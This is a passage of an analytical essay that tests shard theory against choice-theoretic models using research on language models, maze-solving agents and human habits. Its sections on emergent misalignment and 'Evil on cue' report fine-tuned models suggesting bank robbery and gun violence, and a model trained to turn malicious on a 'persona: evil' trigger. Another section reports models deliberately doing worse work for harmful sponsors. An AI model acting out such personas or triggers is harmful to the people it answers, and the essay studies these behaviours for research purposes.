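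In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) shuffled the order of the options to guard against this. They asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI what a speaker would tell someone about something, such as a cake, that the speaker had privately rated from one to five stars. The eight options were four descriptions and their negations. People who want to be both honest and kind often choose an answer like "not amazing" for a one-star cake, a compromise in the same sense as half a pizza.

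Murthy and colleagues explained the models' answers by a weighted sum of three utilities: how informative an answer is, how good it makes the listener feel, and what it conveys about the speaker's balance between honesty and kindness. The weights shifted in understandable ways when a prompt told a model to be informative, kind or both. On held-out answers, the fitted weights had a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights.

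Murthy and colleagues compared their model with random weights, which are a weak baseline, but not with a list of rankings. For any one prompt and star rating, the weighted sum only ranks the eight answers. The held-out answers also came from the same combinations of prompts and models as those used for fitting. A harder test would be to fit the weights on prompts that ask for honesty or kindness alone, then predict the answers when a model is told to be both.

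The prompts don't show what happens when an evaluator is missing, either. Telling the models to make someone feel good lowered the fitted weight on information but also raised the weight on how the speaker comes across. A researcher would have to intervene on the network itself to remove one evaluator and leave the others unchanged.

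## Whether trained networks hold separate and complete rankings

Researchers can change one part of a network and see which of its choices change. Such experiments can't refute Kalai and colleagues, who claim only that certain rankings fit an agent's choices. But treating each shard as a ranking is a claim about what is inside the agent, which these experiments could test.

Suppose the baby were a simulation we could edit. If she had one ranking for juice and another for attention, we could reorder the juice ranking without affecting what she does when the attention ranking applies. But editing a juice-shard might disturb the attention-shard, because the two could share circuits. Strengthening the juice-shard slightly might also shift her choices slightly while the attention-shard was active. The juice ranking would also cover every plan, including stacking blocks and banging a spoon, whereas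 a juice-shard might not.

### Cheese or corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), supervised by Turner, looked for goals inside a network that solves mazes. As far as they knew, nobody had pinpointed a goal inside a trained network of this kind before. Langosco and colleagues had trained the network by reinforcement learning on 100,000 mazes. It takes a picture of the maze as input and outputs each step. During training, it received 10 points for reaching a piece of cheese, which always lay within the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right, so an agent that headed for that corner would usually end up near the cheese.

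When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner. Mini and colleagues examined 5,239 mazes in which the two routes split at some square, which they call the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in about 71 per cent of them. Three distances predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether it would: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in a straight line and in steps. The agent was less likely to go to the cheese when these distances were longer.

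An agent that only wanted to reach the cheese quickly would count steps and ignore the straight-line distance, since cheese just behind a wall can be many steps away. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the goal of reaching it, much as the sight of a pouch activates the juice-shard. But the evidence is thin. Leaving out the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese lowers the accuracy only to 81.7 per cent, and in four of 13 networks with different training regions, that distance had no effect or the opposite effect.

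The agent must go one way or the other at the decision square, so its choices there, like a choice between the whole pizza and none of it, can't show whether it selects one ranking or combines several.

### One number out of 32,768

The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that corresponds to the layout of the maze. Engineers call these numbers activations, a different sense of the word from the activation of a shard. By looking at the grids, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that track the cheese. They then replaced the numbers in those channels with the numbers from another maze. This changed the most likely move at the decision square in 11 per cent of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40 per cent when it was in a different place.

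Setting one number in one channel to a high value often made the agent walk to the corresponding place and ignore the real cheese. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too. The edits worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Perhaps the corner still attracted the agent while the edit drew it elsewhere, but a switching rule that depended on distance could have the same effect.

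Another test suggests that the 11 channels do more than track cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze and measured how much the probabilities of all the agent's moves changed, averaged over every open square in 30 mazes. The change was 0.88 per cent when the other maze had its cheese in the same place and 1.26 per cent when the cheese could be anywhere. If the channels carried only the location of the cheese, the first figure should be close to zero, but it is higher than the 0.60 per cent they got from 11 other channels picked at random. They suspect that they had picked channels with an unusually large influence on the agent's moves. Whether or not they are right, the result fits better with a goal that shares channels with other computations than with a goal that has its own.

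They also computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations in a maze without cheese from its activations in the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector as the agent moved made it much less likely to head for the cheese. Adding a "top-right vector", which they found by comparing a maze with a version that had a path reaching further into the top-right corner, made the agent more likely to head for that corner. In one maze they did both at once and got both effects. This suggests that weakening one influence on the agent need not disrupt the other.

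But the effects don't simply add up. Adding the cheese vector didn't make the agent seek cheese more, and subtracting the top-right vector didn't make it seek the corner less.

It is also unclear whether these edits changed what the agent values. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and the single edited number seems to make the network respond as if the cheese were somewhere else. Similarly, telling a thirsty person that the juice is in the fridge sends them to the fridge without changing how much they like juice. The top-right vector is a better candidate for a change in values, since Mini and colleagues suggest that it raises the priority of reaching the corner.

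### Adding up traits

Engineers use the same kind of subtraction on language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how to find a "persona vector" for a personality trait. They average the model's activations when it shows the trait, average them when it doesn't, and take the difference, v. If h stands for the activations at some layer, they can then replace h with

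h + αv,

where a positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α suppresses it. The textbook also describes later work that extracted ten vectors, one for each end of the Big Five personality traits, and combined them algebraically. To make a model more extraverted and less agreeable, for example, one could add a multiple of one vector and a multiple of another.

The engineers add these vectors at one layer, with the αs as the weights. The result resembles a weighted sum of values, but the network itself doesn't compute the sum, and its later layers need not turn a sum of vectors into a sum of effects, as the maze network shows.

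Persona vectors also show that a complete ranking is easy to find in a network. Any direction ranks every possible state of the network by how far the state lies along it. A direction for agreeableness therefore ranks stacking blocks against banging a spoon, apart from exact ties, even if the difference has no effect on what the model does. To show that a network has a complete ranking in a more interesting sense, researchers have to show that the ranking affects what the network does.

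### From car repairs to bank robbery

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, by training it further on thousands of examples of code with security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that it did so about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions chosen because they showed interesting behaviour, but only 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

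In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and personal finance. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about car maintenance and then asked it for ten ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. If the model had a separate ranking for car advice, the training could have changed that ranking without changing how the model ranked bank robbery.

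Wang and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into simpler features, to see what the training had changed. From 2.1 million features, they picked the ten that most strongly controlled the misalignment and called one of them the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models.

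One explanation is that car advice and general ethics share machinery, as shards might. But the feature could also be a switch between characters. Perhaps GPT-4o can play several, each with its own complete ranking, and fine-tuning made it more likely to play a nasty one. The rankings could then be separate, and fine-tuning would have changed only the rule for selecting among them. Some of Wang and colleagues' other models fit this explanation well, since their written reasoning included statements about taking on a "bad boy" persona. Fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples also made a misaligned model behave well again, which suggests that it hadn't lost its old character.

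*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of overlap. It compares how fine-tuning changed a model's activations on the narrow training prompts and on unrelated test prompts, and finds moderate to high overlap between the two changes. The misalignment was also uneven across questions. This counts slightly against the idea of a clean switch between characters, although a nasty character may also give harmless answers on some subjects.

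Schreiber and Goldstein show that the overlap has limits. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. In one test, the models completed a sentence about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. The secure version of DeepSeek-V3.1 said it would end the friendship, while the insecure version said it would track the person down with a gun. But only two of the 12 models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became more misaligned in both runs.

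The misalignment also appeared late. In the seven runs that produced it, the models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the insecure coding by the last checkpoint before their other behaviour got significantly worse. So even if insecure coding and the wider misalignment share some machinery, ordinary training can change one a great deal before it visibly changes the other.

### Evil on cue

Switches between characters can exist, because researchers have trained them into models. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training examples in which the same health question appears twice, once with a helpful answer and once with the phrase "persona: evil" before it and a malicious answer, such as advice to let a sore ankle fester. After this training, the model shows the evil character only when the phrase is present.

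This model is like the restaurant customer, with the trigger phrase in place of frog's legs, though the phrase is part of the input, not an option on the menu. It shows that a network can learn to switch characters, but the researchers designed the examples to teach this, so we can't conclude that networks usually organize their values this way. We also can't conclude that the evil character would rank every option.

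Prompts that ask a model to play a role come closer to showing complete rankings. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to choose between pairs of outcomes while playing each of several American politicians. They used the choices it made as each politician to give every outcome a utility. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13, so changing a name in the prompt can reorder the whole list.

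This is the best evidence here for complete rankings that a cue selects. But the model is predicting what Sanders or Trump would choose, and it may derive both rankings from the same knowledge of American politics. To test whether the rankings are separate, researchers could fine-tune the model to change a few of the preferences it predicts for Trump, then check whether its predictions for Sanders also changed. Even then, the result would show how the model represents two politicians, and not necessarily the model's own values.

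### Ranking 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues' main experiment used no roles. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent. They gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and fitted these numbers so that the probability of choosing x over y was

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

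where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average utility of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models fitted this formula better. Their preferences also contained fewer cycles, which made up less than 1 per cent of cases for the largest models. GPT-4o's utilities changed little when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions, added typing errors or put a software task before them. This result contradicts any version of shard theory in which every change of input rearranges a model's values.

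But a coherent ranking doesn't count against shards in general, because a sum with fixed weights would also produce one, and these changes may not have affected the weights.

Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple formulas for predicting an outcome's utility from a model's activations as it processes a description of the outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This shows that the network contains information about the ranking, but not that it uses this information to choose, because the researchers didn't test whether editing the information changed the choices.

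Fine-tuning changed one model's utilities to better match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly on pairs drawn from 373 outcomes. On pairs left out of the training, the model's agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. The change would spread to these pairs if the model had one ranking, but also if the training had altered a few concerns, such as fairness or safety, that affect many outcomes.

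### Ties and gaps

A rationale never ranks two outcomes equally, but language models often seem to have no preference between a pair. When Mazeika and colleagues forced a choice in such cases, some models always gave the same label, "A" or "B", regardless of which outcome it referred to. The researchers argue that this pattern indicates indifference. Counting these cases as 50–50 made the fitted utilities predict other choices better.

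A model might instead lack any ranking of the two outcomes. Philosophers distinguish this from indifference by improving one option slightly. Someone who is exactly indifferent between two holidays should choose the first if it comes with a free breakfast, while someone who can't compare them may remain undecided.

Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested preferences between lives in different countries using two rating scales, one with a neutral midpoint and one without. The models ranked the countries when they had to take a side, but not when they could say that the lives were equally valuable. The strict ranking therefore seems to come at least partly from forcing a choice.

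### When a better option loses

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether the rankings stay consistent when the options change. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote three better and three worse versions of each. The seven versions of an outcome about personal freedom, for example, might run from heavy censorship to a completely free press. They compared each version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. If a model has a coherent ranking, a better version should win at least as often as a worse one against the same statement.

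Averaged over 16 model configurations, the win rate rose or stayed level with each better version of an outcome in only 59.5 per cent of cases. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time. A version could therefore beat a worse one directly and still win less often than it did against other outcomes.

The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere along the ladder counts as a failure. Each ladder has six steps, so if each step independently had a 92 per cent chance of avoiding a dip, about 60 per cent of the ladders would pass. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge the strictness and report that the choices showed a reliable upward or downward trend in 77.2 per cent of cases. The models' preferences mostly follow an order, with small departures that a strict ranking wouldn't allow.

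They found no steady improvement with model size. Among three versions of GPT-5.4 without reasoning, the smallest passed 25.3 per cent of the time, the middle one 54.1 and the largest 41.3. Reasoning before answering improved all three scores, but it lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5 to 70.7. Coherence also depended on the subject. With reasoning, the models passed 89 per cent of the time on questions about life and species but only 39 per cent on personal freedom. This gap would be hard to explain if one mechanism ranked everything with equal noise. It is easier to explain if training taught the models about different subjects separately, or if, as Ajayi and colleagues suggest, the models reproduce disagreements in their training data.

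Wording can matter far more than this. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models on two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem in which individual and group interests conflict. The models chose the same option 4.3 per cent of the time under one wording and 68.8 per cent under the other. This fits shard theory, but it also fits a model that has two rankings and switches between them depending on the wording.

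*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem when models estimated how much another person would pay for things. If the person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, they should pay $10 to swap the second for the first. But no single utility function could faithfully summarize the models' answers. The study tested how models represent someone else's values, so it is only indirect evidence about the models' own values.

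### Working for what it prefers

A ranking can fit a model's answers and still have little influence on the rest of its behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, which fitted the accurate rankings described earlier, also tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. It asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or bottom third of the model's own ranking. Three other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake.

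Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work when asked, since work written after an appeal to try hard won 76.8 per cent of the time. They did worse work when winning would fund something harmful, and that work won only 40.5 per cent of the time against work with no sponsor. So the stakes can affect how well a model writes, but an outcome's position in the model's ranking apparently doesn't.

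Mazeika and colleagues had more success with questions that are closer to choices. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. The rankings therefore carry over from forced choices to some other choices, but there is no sign that they carry over to effort. By definition, a shard influences decisions. If a ranking affects a model's stated preferences but not how the model pursues anything, it describes the model's shards poorly, even if it is complete.

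## How acting on a value changes its later strength

A ranking fitted to a language model's answers describes the model as it was when researchers asked the questions. Shard theory also describes how an agent's values change as it acts and receives rewards.

A choice function cannot represent this change because it gives one answer per menu. If the baby, choosing from the same menu A, crawls to the adult on Monday and to the juice on Friday, the obvious fix is to add her history, h, and write her choice as c(A, h), so that the two choices no longer conflict.

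This repair alone lets the model fit any choices, just as describing the options finely enough did. If her history is the list of her past choices, no two of her choices share a history, so a separate ranking for each history fits whatever she does. To describe learning, the model also needs a rule for how the ranking changes from one history to the next.

### Reward and repetition

The statement that a shard is reinforced by its own outputs could describe two different processes. In learning from reward, the shard leads to an act that brings a reward, and the reward strengthens the shard. In learning from repetition, acting on the shard strengthens it whether or not a reward follows.

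Let shard A favour crawling to the juice and shard B favour crawling to the adult. If their strengths are a and b, a softmax like the one in Chan's toy example makes A prevail with probability p = eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ). The baby receives a reward of R_A from the juice or R_B from the adult, and η is the step size, which sets how fast she learns. A plain policy-gradient update, one of the simplest ways of learning from reward, makes these changes:

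| | Probability | Change in A's strength | Change in B's strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prevails | p | +ηR_A(1 − p) | −ηR_A(1 − p) |
| B prevails | 1 − p | −ηR_B p | +ηR_B p |

If we weight the changes in A's strength by their probabilities and add them up, A's expected gain is

ηp(1 − p)(R_A − R_B).

If juice and attention are equally rewarding, the expected gain is zero, however far ahead A already is. A doesn't benefit from being chosen often, because each likely success adds little and each rare failure subtracts a lot.

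Chance can still entrench one of the shards. Suppose both rewards are 1 and η is 0.1. At even odds, each choice moves A's lead over B up or down by 0.1, and a lucky run could increase the lead until A prevails 99 per cent of the time. The typical step is then much smaller, and the lead needs about 25 times as many choices to move as far as it would at even odds. If the baby kept choosing forever, the lead would eventually reverse, but this could take longer than her childhood. Many algorithms subtract the average reward before each update. If the two rewards are equal and certain, every update is then zero and luck has no effect.

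The factor p(1 − p) also slows learning about a better option that the agent rarely takes. If attention is worth 10 and juice 1, B gains an average of 0.225 per choice at even odds, but only 0.009 when A prevails 99 per cent of the time. This is relevant to a disagreement between Chan and the shard theorists over whether training will weed out values that don't closely match the reward, as Chan expects. In the discussion under his summary, one participant imagines that AlphaStar, an AI system that plays StarCraft, could earn a million points from a glitch by performing 300 precise actions. Even with a one in two chance of getting each action right, AlphaStar would succeed about once in 10⁹⁰ attempts, so the points would never affect its training.

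Chan mentions a simpler way for an agent to get stuck. The agent starts out expecting little from any act and always takes the one that looks best. Once an act brings any reward, the agent repeats it forever and never finds out whether the others are better.

Learning from repetition works differently. Suppose that choosing alone adds η to the strength of whichever shard prevailed. A's lead then rises by η with probability p and falls by η with probability 1 − p, so it changes on average by

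η(2p − 1).

This is positive whenever A is ahead, so any lead tends to grow. With η at 0.1, A would go from prevailing 60 per cent of the time to 99 per cent in about 65 choices if the lead changed by its average amount at each choice. In about one case in ten, early luck would put B ahead permanently.

An agent may learn from both reward and repetition. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* models people's choices by combining a controller that learns from reward with a separate tendency to repeat past choices regardless of reward. If we add the two updates above, with the same η for both, and make B's reward one unit higher than A's, A's lead still grows on average once A prevails more than 71 per cent of the time. If B's reward is ten units higher, the threshold is about 95 per cent. The effect of any fixed difference in reward vanishes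 as p approaches 1, but the effect of repetition doesn't, so a sufficiently entrenched shard can keep growing even though following it earns less reward.

In Pope and Turner's examples, a reward reinforces the value, so their theory doesn't imply that acting on a value is enough to strengthen it.

### Staying out of the sweet shop

Chan describes another way for one shard to become stronger than others. Some shards are agentic, meaning they pursue a specific goal strategically in every context. Suppose an agentic health-shard keeps a woman out of the sweet shop, much as Pope and Turner's shopper avoids the sweets aisle. Her sweet-shard then receives no reinforcement, while her health-shard continues to receive it elsewhere. Chan adds that training methods that remove unnecessary circuits could speed up this process.

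In his toy example, she can come to follow the health-shard almost every time without the sweet-shard getting weaker. If both shards start with the same number and only the health-shard's number rises, she follows the health-shard 95 per cent of the time once it is 3 ahead and more than 99 per cent once it is 5 ahead.

This assumes that strength gained elsewhere counts in the sweet shop. But Pope and Turner think a value is most active in the situations where reinforcement built it up. If they are right, a woman who has avoided sweet shops for five years hasn't strengthened her health-shard there. It has gained control over where she goes, but not necessarily over what she does inside a sweet shop. When a child's birthday takes her into one, she may be as likely to give in as before.

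An observer who recorded only her choices could easily miss this. As she stops facing menus with sweets, one ranking explains more and more of her choices, even if her sweet-shard is as strong as ever.

Something also has to reinforce the avoidance. Staying out of a shop doesn't produce the taste of sugar, or much else that a simple reward circuit would respond to. If she learns only from reward, the health-shard needs another source of reward, such as a friend's approval.

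An agent with enough foresight can prevent a rival value from forming. Another comment on Chan's summary gives the example of someone who has always avoided cocaine because he knows he would become addicted.

Chan isn't sure that agentic shards take control by starving their rivals. He expects an agent to become more coherent over time, but thinks this might happen through its shards merging and reconciling. One reader doubted that shards would survive in any significant form once a more agentic part of the mind appeared. Another replied that planning is done by shards acting together, so making an agent better at planning wouldn't make it any less a collection of shards.

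### Rankings with a memory

Economists can reply that rankings need not be permanent. They can let an agent's history change either the rankings or how the agent selects among them, and keep the model testable by restricting which parts of the history matter.

In Bernheim and Rangel's (2004) *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, a person's history changes how they respond to cues. The model has three premises: addicts' drug use is frequently a mistake, experience makes a person more sensitive to cues that trigger mistaken use, and addicts understand this susceptibility and manage it.

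A much simpler example shows how such a process reinforces itself. Suppose a man always ranks abstaining from a drug above using it, but each past use adds 5 percentage points to the chance that a cue will make him use it again. After ten uses, a cue makes him use the drug half the time, and each further use raises the chance again. To predict that chance, an observer needs to know only how many times he has used the drug, not the order of events or what else happened. His past use affects only how often a cue overrides his ranking, not the ranking itself.

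This approach suits Udell's drinker well, including his efforts to avoid the bar. But it treats his drinking as a mistake, whereas Udell treats the alcoholic shard as part of what the drinker values. If that shard grows, his values have changed, and we can't assume that the choices he makes away from alcohol show what he really wants. Bernheim and Rangel's assumption gives them a clear standard for what is good for an addict, which shard theory lacks.

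Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's case-based decision theory (1995) gives history a larger role. An agent remembers past cases, each consisting of a problem, the act it chose and the result. To evaluate an act, the agent multiplies the utility of the result in each case where it chose that act by the similarity between the past problem and the present one, then adds up the products. It chooses the act with the highest total.

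Suppose the baby has gone to the juice five times, with a utility of 2 each time, and to the adult once, with a utility of 9. If all six occasions were exactly like the present one, juice scores 10 and the adult 9, so she goes to the juice. That visit raises the juice's score to 12, and she never returns to the adult. Gilboa and Schmeidler also discuss a version that uses averages instead of totals. Juice then scores 2 and the adult 9, so she goes to the adult. Whether repetition entrenches an act therefore depends on whether the agent adds up past utilities or averages them.

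Even when the agent adds up the utilities of an act's past results, repetition entrenches only acts with good results. Each result with negative utility lowers the act's total, until the agent tries something else.

Similarity gives the theory something close to graded activation. If the baby's memories of juice come from the kitchen and she is now in the garden, they might count for only half as much. Juice then scores 5, so she goes to the adult. The theory thus lets experience in one context carry over to another, as Chan's account of the agentic shard requires.

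Case-based decision theory evaluates every result with a single utility function. It can explain why the baby comes to favour juice, but it doesn't contain a separate juice-shard that could grow while her other concerns stayed the same. The modular learners discussed earlier keep their evaluators separate as they learn.

### Toasters and blind choices

Psychologists have tested whether choosing changes what people like. In a 1956 experiment, Jack Brehm asked women to rate household products, let them choose one of two as a gift, and then asked them to rate the products again. They tended to rate the chosen product higher than before and the rejected one lower. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) reports that studies with this design repeatedly produced the effect over the next 50 years.

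In 2010 Chen and Risen showed that the ratings could move apart even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a woman's true liking is 6 for a toaster and 4 for a lamp, but her ratings are imprecise and she first gives both a 5. She chooses the toaster because she likes it more. Her second ratings will on average be 6 and 4, so the gap grows by 2 although she likes both products as much as before.

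Chen and Risen tested this by having some people choose only after rating everything twice. The choice could not have affected either rating, yet the ratings of the chosen and rejected items still moved apart. According to *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory*, the ratings moved apart as much in this group as in the group that followed the usual order. Izuma and Murayama complain that researchers kept publishing studies with the old design without addressing the problem.

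However, *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes a reply by Sagarin and Skowronski, who point out that the objection depends on how reliably choices reveal preferences. If the woman had tossed a coin, she would have taken the lamp half the time. In those cases, the second ratings would have moved in favour of the rejected toaster, and over many choices the two effects would cancel out.

Better evidence comes from experiments that control the choice. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes a study by Sharot and colleagues in which people believed they were choosing between options but weren't. Such a "blind" choice can't reveal an existing preference, yet people's preferences still shifted afterwards. Risen and Chen accept this method as a valid answer to their objection.

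Choosing something probably makes people like it more, even when the thing itself gives no reward. This supports a form of learning from repetition, but it doesn't establish that a lead keeps growing, because these experiments measure the effect of a single choice. The change in liking may also have another cause. *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory* links it to memory of past events. A person who remembers choosing the toaster may be justifying the choice to herself, which isn't the same as strengthening whatever circuit produced it.

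### Habits that nobody rewarded

Research on habits concerns acts repeated many times. In *Habits without Values*, Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019) built a computational model in which taking an action directly strengthens the tendency to take it again, whatever the outcome. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues find this idea in William James's work of 1890.

In classic experiments, researchers train an animal to work for food and then make the food unappealing, for instance by pairing it with illness. If the animal has been trained for long enough, it may keep working for the food anyway. The model reproduces this behaviour, as well as the persistence of habits when the food no longer depends on the action and the tendency to repeat earlier choices when offered the same options many times. But the model was designed with many of these results in mind, and it could fit them and still be wrong about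 the mechanism.

The model strengthens recent actions, which suggests that older ones should count for less. Forgetting can prevent a lead from growing. Suppose that after each choice, the strength of the chosen action moves a tenth of the way towards 1 and the strength of the other moves a tenth of the way towards 0. If L is A's lead, it changes on average by

0.1(2p − 1 − L).

The lead therefore stops growing when it reaches 2p − 1. Repetition entrenches a habit only if the habit affects later choices strongly enough. If p = 1/(1 + e^(−kL)), where L is the lead and k is the strength of this effect, any lead fades on average when k is 2 or less. When k is 3, a small lead grows until the agent chooses A about 93 per cent of the time.

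Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, tested whether repeating a choice affects people's later choices. In one task, participants earned points by choosing between two geometric shapes, with 160 choices a day for five days. Two of the shapes were each worth 5 points. One usually appeared beside a shape worth 3 points, and the other beside a shape worth 7. Someone who always took the better shape would choose the first 5-point shape 150 times over the five days and the second 50 times. A final test offered the two 5-point shapes together.

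A second task involved no rewards. Participants saw two abstract figures and had half a second to select the one with a frame around it. For one pair, the frame appeared around the same figure in 80 per cent of 600 trials, so participants selected it about 480 times and the other about 120. They later chose freely between the figures.

Nebe and colleagues found that choosing something more often in training led to a stronger habit at test, and concluded that habits may arise without external reinforcement. The first task alone wouldn't justify this conclusion, because the shape people chose more often had also usually been the better one on the screen. They may have learned to think of it as a winner even though they knew both shapes were worth 5 points. The unrewarded task avoids this problem, though participants might still have guessed what the experimenters expected. The study also found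 no association between these habits and the everyday habits people reported, so we don't know how much the habits formed in the experiment matter outside it.

These findings are a problem for shard theory's definition, because a tendency that grew from repetition alone doesn't stem from past reinforcement events in Pope and Turner's sense. It therefore isn't a shard, however much it affects decisions. They could widen the definition to include such tendencies, but they would then need one update for reinforcement and another for repetition. Repeating an action may also strengthen only the tendency to perform it, and not the value behind it. For example, an animal with a strong habit of working for food can keep working when it no longer wants the food.

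### Rewards from a coin toss

Engineers can remove the information from a reward and see whether training still has an effect. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics language model. The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each problem, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. Training with correct rewards raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, by 29.1 percentage points, and training with randomly assigned rewards still raised it by 21.4 points. An earlier version of the paper reports a gain of 24.1 points from rewarding incorrect answers.

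Rewarding answers by coin toss favours no behaviour, so the expected change under the plain policy-gradient update would be zero. But training strengthened the model's existing habit of reasoning by writing computer code, which it didn't run. The model did this in 65 per cent of its answers before training and in over 90 per cent after training with uninformative rewards.

Shao and colleagues attribute the change to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far an update can move the probability of each token, or piece of text. Suppose the limit is 20 per cent in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't reach the upper limit, because that would take its probability above 1, but it can reach the lower one. Once random updates have pushed the token down far enough, clipping blocks further downward pushes but still allows upward ones, so a common token becomes more probable on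 average. The increase comes from this asymmetry and not from any rule that strengthens whatever the model does, although it looks like learning from repetition.

Critics dispute what caused the higher scores and what they mean. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the model had already seen the MATH-500 problems and that random rewards led it to retrieve memorized answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that the model could reconstruct 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 when given the first 60 per cent of each problem, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. Random rewards produced no meaningful improvement on newly generated ten-step calculations. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also proposes that uninformative rewards activate memorization at the expense of general reasoning.

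*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) challenges the clipping explanation, arguing that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how spread out the model's choices are and don't use any information in the rewards. Its experiments used training problems that don't appear in the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. This makes it less likely that the model had memorized them, but it doesn't address test problems the model has already seen.

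The gains also depend on the model. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards often failed to help Llama3 and OLMo2, two other language model families. *Checking the Checkers* concludes that the cause remains unresolved because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping. It adds that the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer maths exam.

This dispute matters less for shard theory than for improving models at mathematics. In either case, training strengthened something the model could already do, without rewards that favoured it. But neither writing code nor recalling answers is clearly a value, and the effect depends on the model, so we can't expect training to strengthen every network's habits this way.

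*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that the input can determine what random rewards strengthen. It replaced maths questions with random tokens and rewarded a partly trained OLMo-2 model's answers by coin toss. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a maths problem, the model's accuracy on separate test problems rose from 20.5 per cent to as much as 68.5 per cent. Training on the random tokens alone had a very different result. The same pattern appeared in a Qwen model and a Llama model. A history of only the model's answers and rewards would omit the instruction, which caused the difference between the two results.

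## How reflection revises conflicting values

Reinforcement can change a person's values without her noticing. Reflective revision begins when she notices that two of her values conflict and decides what to do about it. To decide, she needs to know more than how each value ranks her options.

### Two jobs

Turner has discussed an imaginary agent that cares about dogs and diamonds. Suppose a woman has these two values and gets two job offers. Job p is full-time work at a diamond mine, and job q is part-time work there, which leaves her time for dogs. If she can't choose, she loses both offers, and both values score 0.

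| | Diamonds | Dogs | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job p | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.10 |
| Job q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Neither job | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If she adds up the scores, she takes p. If she multiplies them, as in John Nash's theory of bargaining, she takes q.

Her rankings alone can't determine which job she chooses. The diamond ranking is p, q, neither, and the dog ranking is q, p, neither. If we swap the two jobs and swap the two values, we get the same pair of rankings. Any rule that uses only the rankings, treats the values alike and has no built-in bias toward either job must therefore produce a tie. De Clippel and Eliaz's balancing rule, for instance, gives each job a score of 1. The multiple-rationale model allows her to take either job, because each is the best option under one ranking.

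The scores break the tie only with further assumptions. Adding them assumes that a point for diamonds is worth the same as a point for dogs. If we doubled all the dog scores, p would total 1.2 and q 1.5, so she would take q. Multiplying the scores doesn't require this assumption, because doubling one value's scores doubles both products, so their order stays the same.

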